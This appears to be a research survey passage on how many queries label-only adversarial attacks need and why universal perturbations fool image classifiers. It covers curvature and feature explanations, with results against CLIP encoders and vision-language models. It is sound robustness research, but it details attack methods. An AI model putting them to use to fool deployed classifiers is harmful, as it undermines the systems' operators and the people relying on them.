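The minimum in the table assumes that the normal could point anywhere. If most of its length comes from a few entries, there are far fewer possible directions to tell apart. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues use this in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (2022) to estimate gradients from comparisons. One of their motivating examples is an exoskeleton for people who have difficulty walking. Users may find it hard to rate their comfort numerically, but they can usually tell which of two settings is more comfortable.

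They measure sparsity by a number s, chosen so that the sum of the gradient's absolute entries is at most √s times its Euclidean length. A gradient with s equal entries and zeros elsewhere meets this condition exactly. Their estimator starts from the same signed sum of random probes as HopSkipJumpAttack, then looks for the vector that agrees best with it among those that satisfy the sparsity condition. In effect, this shrinks all the entries and sets the smallest to zero, which removes much of the noise. An earlier theorem on one-bit measurements, which they apply, shows that it is enough to have

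m ≥ C δ^(−2) (p − ½)^(−2) s log(2d/s)

measurements for an error of at most √δ, with high probability. Here p is the chance that an answer is correct and C is an unspecified constant.

For an ImageNet picture with s = 1,000, the factor s log(2d/s) is about 5,700, which is 26 times smaller than d. The theorem does not give an actual query count, because C is unknown and the number of measurements grows with the fourth power of the required accuracy. The reduction disappears if the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, since s is then close to d. The previous section's searches in smaller spaces rely on a related assumption, that a few coarse patterns capture much of the normal.

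The theorem concerns signs of inner products, which labels at a flat boundary provide. Cai and colleagues' guarantee for their complete search, SCOBO, also requires a convex function, meaning one that never curves downwards, and comparisons between any two points. Neither the margin function of a neural network nor a ray distance is generally convex.

### Boundaries that are hard to predict

So far, the attacker has had to find the boundary's normal at one point. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to prepare an attack on a whole distribution of inputs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a small change to every input. The rule succeeds if it causes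 at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could.

Their main theorem again counts outcomes. Let P be the largest share of the classifiers that training might produce against which any single rule succeeds, and let κ be the allowed chance of failure. The attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P)

queries. If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, and κ is 0.01, the minimum is 20 queries. An unpredictable boundary makes P small, but because of the logarithm, P has to be extremely small before the minimum becomes large.

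The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the learning algorithm, even for the same task. Suppose two classes lie on parallel line segments in a plane. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so its boundary zigzags according to where the examples happen to fall, and learning about one stretch reveals almost nothing about distant ones. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker who must come within a fixed fraction of the best possible attack needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the boundary is a straight line instead, two binary searches find two points on it, which determine the whole line.

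The results for neural networks are weaker. One example is a network with a single hidden layer of squared units, trained to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the minimum number of queries for this network grows in proportion to d, but they prove this only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap.

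Another theorem links the minimum number of queries to the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the classifier's error rate is δ, an attacker with full knowledge can cause errors on a share η of inputs, and each input near the data has at most a Cδ chance of being misclassified, over the possible training sets. Then an attacker relying on queries needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) of them. An earlier experiment on the spheres gave estimates of 10^(−20) for δ and one half for η. With these values, the bound is only 64 queries even if C is 1, the most favourable value for the defender.

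None of these theorems limits a search on a single image, which Głuch and Urbanke treat as a separate question. The theorems also require two perfectly separable classes. The attacker's rule covers all inputs but may change each one differently, so it is not a universal perturbation.

### When labels are sometimes wrong

Random errors reduce the information in each label. If a two-way answer is wrong 10% of the time, it carries at most 0.53 of a bit, so a binary search that took 26 queries would need about 49 even if it used the answers ideally. Ordinary binary search cannot use extra queries to make up for errors, because it never corrects a mistake.

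Wrong labels affect averages much less. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the signal from random probes is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so reaching the same cosine takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes. This is 23% more at 5% noise, 56% more at 10% and four times as many at 25%. The factor (p − ½)^(−2) in the sparse estimator's theorem has the same effect.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built PopSkipJump around this difference. Its line search assumes that the chance of seeing the original label follows an S-shaped curve, and estimates the curve's steepness, the boundary's position and the noise level. Every few queries, it calculates how many probes the next normal estimate will need, and it stops the line search once continuing would use at least as many queries as it would save in probes. It then sends enough probes to match the accuracy that HopSkipJumpAttack would have without noise.

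Another option is to repeat each query and take a majority vote. On handwritten digits with 10% of labels changed, HopSkipJumpAttack with three votes per point used 2.3 times as many queries as PopSkipJump, and its median perturbation was still twice as large.

Probe length also matters. If the label probabilities change gradually across the boundary, a very short probe lands where both labels are almost equally likely, so its label gives little information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore used much longer probes and found that lengthening them by several orders of magnitude barely affected HopSkipJumpAttack's results on classifiers without noise. This suggests that rounding pixel values need not be a serious obstacle.

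Some defences add randomness, for example by cropping each input at random, adding noise to it or switching off random parts of the network. On 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small against such defences as HopSkipJumpAttack found against the undefended networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the defences add almost no robustness, but they are judging robustness by the size of the perturbations. At high noise levels an attack could take a million queries, so the randomness would still help a defender who limits queries.

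### Which results are limits?

The counting lower bounds apply to every possible search, but only when the search must work across a set of classifiers that it cannot tell apart in advance. For one fixed network and one image, the minimum is a single query, because some search will happen to try a successful perturbation first. A meaningful minimum for real image classifiers would depend on which boundaries training is likely to produce, and none of these theorems describes those for modern networks.

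The alignment formula describes one estimator, and other theorems also concern particular algorithms. Xu and colleagues prove the 1/T² rate for ARS-OPT under its assumptions, and Liu and colleagues compare DPAttack with particular baseline searches. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derive the expected cosine for ray searches that combine random directions with gradients from surrogate models, and show how much the surrogates improve it. None of these results establishes whether another search could use fewer queries.

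Searches on ImageNet succeed with far fewer queries than accurately estimating the boundary's normal would require. DPAttack can succeed with a median of about 40 queries because the allowed perturbation is much larger than the smallest one that works, and because the search starts from a good guess.

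## Why does a perturbation found for one image usually fail on others?

In *Decision-BADGE*, Yu and colleagues dismiss few-query boundary methods as a way to find universal perturbations, but they do not test this by adding one image's perturbation to other images. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) takes the same view, calling Boundary Attack's perturbations input-dependent.

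A perturbation found for one image usually fails on others, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) concluded that adversarial perturbations "generalize across different clean examples", because the direction of a perturbation matters more than the point it starts from. However, the paper measured transfer between models, and each perturbation was added to the image it was made for.

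### What the search is designed to find

HopSkipJumpAttack looks for the misclassified point closest to one image x, and its objective includes no other image. If two perturbations both change the label of x, the smaller one scores better, even if the larger one would also fool a thousand other images.

The search also makes all its queries near x. In the ImageNet tests by Chen and colleagues, the last 15,000 of 20,000 queries typically fell within about three units of x. A picture from another class is much further away, about 85 units in the targeted attacks by Reza and colleagues.

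The searcher collects labels close to x, so they learn the boundary's normal vector at only one place. Near another image, the boundary may have a different normal vector and may separate a different pair of classes. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 possible pairs.

Finally, minimising the perturbation's size leaves almost no margin. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, ends its last binary search just past the boundary. Suppose a second image has a flat boundary with the same normal as the first. The perturbation changes the second image's label only if that image is at least as close to its boundary as the first is to its own, which happens about half the time for two images picked at random. If the normals differ by an angle a, the second image's distance to its boundary must be at most cos a times the first's.

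Some label-only searches do less to minimise the perturbation. For example, the Bayesian optimisation method of Shukla and colleagues stops at the first successful perturbation, which may put the image well past the boundary.

A perturbation just large enough to fool one model on an image will often fool another model on the same image if it is made slightly longer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the boundaries of pairs of models around the same image and found that, for most pairs, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary. On a different image, making the perturbation longer helps only if its direction is also roughly right for that image.

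### An example with perpendicular normals

Suppose each of N images lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and let nᵢ be the unit normal pointing from image i to its boundary. Adding a vector v to image i makes it reach or cross that boundary if nᵢ·v is at least 1. The shortest such v is nᵢ itself.

If all the normals are perpendicular to one another, nᵢ·nⱼ is zero for any two different images, so adding any multiple of nᵢ to image j moves it no closer to its boundary. A vector that works for all N images needs a component of at least 1 along each of the N normals, so its norm is at least √N. For 100 images, that is 10. Fooling only 80 of them would still take a norm of √80, or about 8.9.

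Now suppose that the normals have something in common:

nᵢ = cu + √(1 − c²) eᵢ.

Here u is a direction shared by all the images, the eᵢ are private directions, and all of these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let m be the average of the normals. If nᵢ·v is at least 1 for every image, then m·v is also at least 1, so v cannot be shorter than 1/‖m‖. A vector of exactly this length along m works for every image. Working out the length of m gives the smallest norm:

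‖v‖ = 1/√(c² + (1 − c²)/N).

The table compares this with how long one image's perturbation would have to be, when scaled up, to work on the others. Since nᵢ·nⱼ = c², that length is 1/c².

| Shared component c | Shortest vector for 100 images | Shortest vector for 10,000 images | One image's perturbation, stretched to work on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | Never works |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 25 |
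| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4 |

With a shared component of c = 0.2, the best vector for 10,000 images is only slightly longer than the best one for 100, because its norm never exceeds 1/c. A perturbation found for one image works poorly on the others because most of its length lies along a direction specific to that image, which doesn't affect them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient and enough length. This is correct in the example whenever c is above zero, but the perturbation may have to be 25 times its original length.

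Real networks cannot match the first row of the table. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) gives √d times the distance from an ImageNet image to the boundary as about 20,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. The distance is therefore about 50, and a universal perturbation with an l2 norm of 2,000 is about 39 times as long. If the boundaries were flat and equally distant, with perpendicular normals, a vector of that length could fool at most 39², or about 1,500, images. The paper's universal perturbation for CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, fooled over 42,000 of the 50,000 validation images. In the flat model, a shared component of about 0.025 would be enough to explain this, but curved boundaries could explain it too.

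### Two classes on opposite sides

In a two-class linear classifier, all inputs share the same boundary normal, but a step that moves one class towards the boundary moves the other away from it, as the toy example showed. A single vector can therefore fool at most half the data if the classes are equally common.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguish between a universal vector, which is added to every point, and a universal direction, which can be added to some points and subtracted from others. Because the sign can vary, one direction can fool the classifier on all the points. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed every pixel value by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of the classifier's weight for that pixel, and reversed the whole pattern for one of the two digits. This raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.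 Without the reversal, the pattern would have pushed one of the digits further onto the correct side of the boundary.

The limit of one half is achievable. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that for any linear classifier that separates a dataset, some perturbation fools all the points with a given label. But the shortest perturbation that fools a single point can fool only points of the same class that are at least as close to the boundary, which is about a quarter of the data on average.

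With more than two classes, the limit is less severe. In a linear classifier, adding v changes each class's score by the same amount for every image. Images already in the class whose score gains most keep their label, and all others can change. With ten equally common classes, one vector can therefore fool at most 90% of the images. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the maximum is 99.9%, so this obstacle alone would hardly matter.

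### A comparison at equal length

The 2016 paper includes a control experiment on CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with four other vectors:

- a random vector
- a perturbation computed for one randomly picked image, using DeepFool or the fast gradient sign method (a single step along the signs of the gradient)
- the sum of the perturbations for all the images used to compute the universal one
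- the average ImageNet picture

They scaled each vector to the same l2 norm, added it to the validation images and counted how many labels changed. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed the labels of 85% of the images, compared with 10% for random vectors. The paper plots the results for the other vectors as curves without listing the values, but describes the rates for all the alternatives as "much smaller" than the universal perturbation's.

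The one-image perturbation was as long as the universal one, so it can't have done so much worse because it was too short. Its direction was evidently wrong for most other images. DeepFool's perturbations are normally around 50 units long on this scale, so the test scaled this one to roughly 40 times its usual length.

The poor result for the sum is more surprising, because in the example with a shared component, the sum of the per-image perturbations points in exactly the best direction. On a real network, the perturbations may partly cancel. In the toy classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, the shortest steps to the boundary from (1, 1) and (2, 2) are (0.36, 0.48) and (−0.48, −0.64). Their sum, (−0.12, −0.16), changes neither label. Stretching it would eventually change the label of (2, 2), but never that of (1, 1). Simply adding up boundary information from many images is therefore not enough.

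The control experiment is evidence that a perturbation computed from one image usually fails on others, but some later papers describe the 2016 results as if they showed the opposite. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites the 2016 paper for the finding that a perturbation that fools one image can have a similar effect on another. That is true of a universal perturbation, which an attacker computes from many images.

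### Later tests

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, studied how each kind of perturbation affects VGG19, another image classifier. They fed the network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two separately, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes. They then measured how strongly the scores for the sum correlated with those for each part. To check this measure, they added together pairs of ordinary pictures. When the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two pictures, that picture's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's scores in 96% of cases.

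When a universal perturbation was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum resembled its scores for the perturbation alone more than those for the image alone. When the perturbation was made for that one image, the scores for the sum were closer to the image's, even though the label had changed. The network responded to the per-image perturbation alone much as it does to noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms meaningful features only in combination with its image, which would explain why it fails on other images. However, their main analysis uses a single image, and they did not measure how often a per-image perturbation fools the network on others.

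Networks that play Atari games also provide a counterexample. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a perturbation for one randomly chosen screen and added it to every screen of another run of the same game. The perturbations had a fixed length, and random noise of that length did little harm. The table gives the resulting loss of score, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the network did as badly as if it had chosen the worst move every time.

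| Game | Carlini and Wagner | Elastic-net | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| RoadRunner | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| TimePilot | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| BankHeist | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| JamesBond | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The Carlini and Wagner method is closer to a boundary search, since it minimises the l2 norm. Its perturbations did great damage in three games and much less in the other three. Perturbations from the elastic-net method, which also favours changing fewer pixels, carried over better.

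A large loss of score doesn't imply a high fooling rate, because a few wrong moves can ruin a game. In CrazyClimber, the perturbation kept pushing the player towards the same move, which left it stuck in one place. Screens from one game also look far more alike than ImageNet photographs do. But this similarity can't fully explain why the perturbations carry over, because an elastic-net perturbation computed in a different game caused 99% of the CrazyClimber player's possible loss of score. Per-image perturbations can evidently carry over when a network reacts to the same direction on almost every input.

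None of these tests used a label-only search. The closest is a version of Yu and colleagues' universal search that uses only one image for each update. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it had a success rate of 21.0%, compared with 87.7% for batches of 256 images and 10.5% for random noise about as long as their usual perturbations. But the one-image version went through all 50,000 training images four times, so it did not produce a per-image perturbation. It used about 400,000 queries, while the version with batches of 256 used about 102 million, so its low success rate may come from having too few labels.

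Label-only searches probably transfer no better than the white-box methods. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack's median perturbation had an l2 norm of 9.75 on the 0 to 1 scale, above the limit of 7.8 for universal perturbations (2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale), but the estimates of the boundary's normal are still nearly random at that stage. After 20,000 queries, the direction fits the image much better, but the perturbation is only about a ninth of the universal limit. Scaling it up to that limit would repeat the 2016 control experiment with a noisier direction.

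### What a universal search can reuse

Yu and colleagues are therefore probably right about what these searches produce, at least for image classifiers. Their argument does not rule out using the same techniques with a different objective. For example, the universal algorithm in the 2016 paper builds its vector from DeepFool steps to the boundary. It computes each step from an image with the current perturbation added, and skips images whose labels that perturbation already changes.

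Labels can also guide the search for a shared perturbation, as in *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020). The earlier *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* keeps the ray distance and binary search of Opt. It redefines the distance along a direction as the smallest length at which the labels change for all, or a chosen share, of the N sample images. The binary search works much as before, but testing one length can take N queries instead of one.

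## What do the boundaries near different images have in common?

One fixed perturbation can fool a classifier on most images only if the boundaries near those images have something in common. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) gave the first evidence that they do. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute one perturbation for each network and norm. The table gives the fooling rates on all 50,000 validation images, with norms on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

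| Network | l2 norm of 2,000 | l-infinity norm of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A pattern computed from only 500 training images fooled GoogLeNet on over 30% of the validation images, although at least half of the 1,000 classes had no example among the 500. Later methods do much better with 500 images. On AlexNet, the 2016 algorithm reached a fooling rate of 48.7%, while the method introduced in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reached 96.1%.

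An explanation must also account for two other findings from 2016. Shuffling the training images produced a different universal perturbation each time, and the cosine between any two of five such perturbations was at most 0.1. A network therefore has many universal perturbations that are nearly perpendicular to one another. The perturbations also made the network assign most images to a few dominant labels, although nothing in the algorithm targeted those labels.

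### Normals from many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues computed the shortest perturbation needed to reach CaffeNet's decision boundary from each of many validation images. Each perturbation points along the boundary's normal vector. They scaled the perturbations to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the columns line up with each of a set of perpendicular directions, ranked from strongest to weakest. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals are parallel, so only one singular value is above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random vectors fall slowly, so most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

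To test whether this subspace matters, the researchers drew a random vector from its first 100 dimensions, gave it an l2 norm of 2,000 and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

Flat boundaries could account for a rate like this. A norm of 2,000 is about 39 times the typical distance to the boundary. If every normal lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, a random vector of that length would have a component along a given normal of about 3.9 times the typical distance, either towards the boundary or away from it, and would cross the boundary about 40% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because the same calculation predicts that noise from the whole space would fool almost no images, when it actually fools 10%. The calculation uses the typical distance for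 every image, but distances vary and some images are very close to the boundary.

### The flat model

In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that every image is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary, and that an m-dimensional subspace contains at least a share 1 − ξ of the length of almost every normal. There is then a vector v of norm

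√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

for which x + v or x − v has a new label, for at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is 2.718. Since the sign may differ from image to image, this is a universal direction, not a universal vector.

The proof picks v at random:

1. Draw v from the sphere of radius ρ inside the subspace.
2. Take any one image. One of the two signs works if v has a component of at least 1 along the normal, in either direction. In m dimensions, a random vector of length ρ typically has a component of about ρ/√m along a fixed direction. With ρ equal to the norm above, the component is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ.
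3. This holds for almost every image, so a random v works on at least a share 1 − δ of images on average. At least one v must do as well as the average.

The norm grows with √m and not with √d, so it can be far smaller than the norm random noise needs, though the theorem's constant is loose. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, because its normals are differences between ten weight vectors. With δ = 0.1 and ξ = 0, the theorem gives a norm of 49.5. An exact calculation of the probability in step 2 reduces this to 21.8, and no smaller norm would suffice if the normals pointed evenly in all directions within the subspace. If they pointed only along nine perpendicular axes, a vector with a component of 1 along each axis would reach every boundary, and its norm would be 3. For comparison, random noise across all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image would need a norm of about 440 to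 reach the boundary for 90% of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that the flat model cannot fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. The normals of a deep network typically span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the theorem's norm large. This argument is weak by itself, because that norm is only an upper limit, and in the nine-axis example it is 16 times too high. Their experiments are better evidence against the model.

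### The curved model

Suppose the boundary's nearest point is straight above an image, at distance 1. If the boundary is flat, moving sideways never reaches it. Now suppose the boundary bends towards the image, so that the region with the original label fits inside a disc of diameter 10. The image divides the vertical diameter into lengths of 1 and 9. By the intersecting chords theorem, the image leaves the disc after a sideways step of √(1 × 9) = 3, left or right.

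The same sideways step also works on an image whose nearest boundary point is straight below it. An upward step would move that image further from its boundary. The sideways step works whichever way the normals point, as long as the boundaries bend towards their images in the same sideways direction.

The second theorem makes this precise. It assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every image, a random direction has a curvature of at least κ with probability 1 − β. Some vector v then changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images, and its norm is at most

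(1/κ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√κ.

This v is a universal vector. In the theorem's inequality, 1/κ is the diameter of the disc divided by the shortest distance, so the example has κ = 0.1. The paper's caption calls 1/κ the radius. The first term is a safety margin, because a random v may point slightly away from the boundary, by an amount that shrinks like 1/√m. The second term accounts for the sideways step.

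With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 34 for κ = 0.01 and 5.6 for κ = 0.1, so more curvature allows a smaller universal perturbation. Even a slight bend would be enough to explain the ImageNet results. A sideways step of 39 exits a disc whose diameter is about 1,500 times the shortest distance, or roughly 75,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than the norm of an average ImageNet picture. But the bend has to continue over the whole length of the step, not just near the closest boundary point, and most images have to share it.

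### Random vectors from a curved subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the curved model on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends there. They averaged these matrices and kept the subspace spanned by the few directions with the largest average positive curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was positively curved on average along random directions from this subspace, as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

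They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to one fifth of the norm at which random noise fools the network on most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well, but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same length from a subspace built from the normals changed clearly fewer labels.

If each image had a single flat boundary, random vectors could fool the network on at most half of the images on average, because v and −v are equally likely and only one of them can cross. A rate of nearly 85% therefore means that many images can cross a boundary along both v and −v. Positive curvature would produce this, but so would a second boundary on the other side of the image, which is quite possible with ten classes. The cross-sections that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted favour curvature.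 The boundary was nearly flat along random directions but bent strongly towards the image along universal perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, even though that algorithm makes no explicit use of curvature.

A subspace of suitable directions also explains why universal perturbations are so varied and why training on a few of them helps so little. In the 2016 paper, five extra rounds of training on images with universal perturbations reduced the fooling rate of new ones on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%. After another five rounds with fresh perturbations, the rate rose to 80.0%. Different networks also share part of this subspace, since the first few directions for LeNet and for a second CIFAR-10 network nearly coincided.

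A label-only searcher cannot build this subspace directly. The Hessian for a single CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million distinct entries, and a label gives only the sign of the margin function. The searcher could measure how much the boundary bends in one direction by finding three nearby boundary points with binary searches, but would first have to know which direction to test. Normals are easier to estimate. Estimating 100 normals on CIFAR-10, each with a cosine of 0.5 to the true one, would take about 160,000 labels by the alignment formula for averaged probes.

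### A new measurement of curvature

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured curvature on larger CIFAR-10 networks. Their results seem to contradict the curved model. At the boundary points nearest to 50 test images, the boundary of a normally trained ResNet-50 had both positive and negative curvatures, but the mean tended to be negative, so the boundary bent away from the image on average. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, the boundary was flatter and further from the images.

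A negative mean does not rule out the curved model, because the mean covers 3,071 directions and the model needs positive curvature in only a few of them. Paiton and colleagues also looked at smaller subspaces, but for each image they chose the directions in which the boundary was closest. They point out that these are not the directions that universal perturbations share. It is therefore still unknown whether a modern network has shared, positively curved directions.

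Paiton and colleagues also criticise the earlier method of computing curvature. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every curvature should be 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by 150 on average. This error probably matters less than it seems. The formula printed in the thesis omits the step that scales the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues also tested another group's formula, which includes this step, and its errors were exactly what one extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce. The 2017 analysis describes a proper projection onto the boundary's tangent, which requires the scaling. The fooling rate of nearly 85% comes directly from counting changed labels, so it doesn't depend on whether the curvature values were accurate.

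### Curved directions as class features

The geometry does not explain why a network has such directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that the network uses them to recognise classes. For each class, they pushed images from other classes to its boundary, averaged the Hessians there and extracted the directions of greatest curvature. They then moved test images along each direction and recorded the class scores.

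One positively curved direction of a CIFAR-10 network looks like faint diamond stripes. Adding or subtracting this pattern made the network label pictures of almost anything "frog". The "frog" score rose on both sides of a central point, and the curve had nearly the same shape for every image. Positive curvature here means that the "frog" region lies on both sides of an image along this direction, wherever the image starts. This curvature would also explain the dominant labels of 2016. Negatively curved directions moved frogs out of their class, while flat directions changed almost nothing.

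Jetley and colleagues also removed everything from the images except their components along chosen directions. Keeping a relatively small number of the most curved directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from several attacks lay mostly in the same curved directions. If this is right, a defence cannot delete those directions without losing accuracy. Shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again, which removes some of the directions, reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Per-image perturbations then fooled the network on 41.7% of images, but on 88.3% once they were ten times as long.

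For most of their later tests, Jetley and colleagues used the main directions of a set of DeepFool perturbations, which are normals, instead of second derivatives. They found the same relation between directions and accuracy. This does not contradict the poorer result for normals on LeNet, because that experiment measured fooling rates and this one measured accuracy on stripped-down images. It suggests that normals, which can be found from labels, contain much of the same information as second derivatives. A method from *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) also needs only first derivatives. It looks for the input direction that most changes the values in one of the network's hidden layers, and produces fairly good universal perturbations from a few images.

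### Patterns that outweigh the image

Zhang and colleagues explain universal perturbations without geometry. When they compared class scores, the perturbations influenced the scores more than the images did, so they regard a universal perturbation as a strong feature in itself and the image as noise added to it. The effect was weaker for untargeted perturbations than for one aimed at "sea lion". With that perturbation added, an image's scores had almost no correlation with its original scores.

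If images are only background noise, it should hardly matter which images are used to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images, and did about as well as methods that use the original training data.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same dominance inside the network. They measured the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few neurons are much more active than the rest. Images with a targeted universal perturbation produced abnormally low entropy in the deep layers, close to that of the perturbation alone. Fine-tuning seven networks on images altered to lower this entropy reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage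 points. This fits the feature account. But fine-tuning on altered images is also a form of adversarial training, which flattens boundaries, so the curved model would predict some improvement too.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with targeted per-image ones on ten groups of ImageNet classes in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. When magnified, the universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the heads of dogs and birds, and the patches that looked most like the target were the most effective. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, while the per-image ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

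However, the universal perturbations contained much less of what a network needs to recognise the class. Park and colleagues added a perturbation towards a random class to each training image, relabelled the image as that class and trained a new network on the result. The perturbations were the only clue to the new labels. The new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when trained with per-image perturbations and 23.2% when trained with universal ones. Guessing would give 10%. In a separate series, accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.4% for eight images to 34.3% for 16 and 21.8% for 32. Requiring a perturbation to work on every image evidently excludes most of the features that per-image perturbations use and leaves only a few crude ones.

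### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, studied CLIP encoders, which classify a picture by finding the class name that matches it best. They computed a single pattern, with an l-infinity norm of 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, that moves the encoder's output for a picture away from its original value. Over nine encoders that they had not used to compute it, seven of them transformers, the pattern removed an average of 75.6% of the accuracy across eight datasets. On ImageNet the loss was 63.4%. (These figures are relative losses of accuracy, not fooling rates.)

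The same pattern also disrupted large vision-language models, though less consistently. On one standard set of photographs, BLIP2's captioning score fell by 64.1% and LLaVA's by 29.6%. On one question-answering dataset, MiniGPT-4's score fell by only 4.0%.

A CLIP encoder has no class boundaries until someone supplies the class names, yet one pattern reduced accuracy on traffic signs, cars and food. What the images share must therefore lie in the encoder itself rather than in the boundary between any particular pair of classes, which fits the feature account better. The patterns' appearance also supports that account. Although Huang and colleagues had set no target, many patterns looked like buildings mixed with scraps of text, and encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that resembled such pictures. However, the encoders associated some of the building-like patterns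 with cheese, so what people see in a pattern can differ from what an encoder detects.

The training method seems to matter more than the architecture. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways on the same ImageNet pictures. Universal perturbations reduced accuracy by 50% after training with labels and by 38% after training with MoCoV3, which uses no labels. Switching to a transformer made the MoCoV3 network less robust but made the network trained with DINO, another label-free method, more robust. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

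None of these studies measured curvature along shared directions in a transformer, so the curved model is untested on this widely used kind of network. The feature account has been tested on more kinds of network, but it is vaguer because, unlike the two theorems, it does not predict how large a universal perturbation must be. The two accounts are compatible, since Jetley and colleagues found that the curved directions of convolutional networks act as class features. The feature account is more encouraging for a searcher who has only labels, because a search can try candidate patterns on many images without computing second derivatives.

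## How does the search change when one perturbation must fool many images?

HopSkipJumpAttack and its successors shrink one number, the distance from an image to the boundary. A universal perturbation has to deal with a different stretch of boundary near every image, so the searcher needs another objective. The usual one is the fooling rate over N sample images, x₁ to x_N:

F(v) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xᵢ + v) ≠ C(xᵢ)], with ‖v‖ ≤ ξ.

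The bracketed term is 1 if adding v changes the label of image i, and 0 otherwise. The searcher needs N queries to get the original labels, then N more to test each candidate v.

### Comparing two candidates

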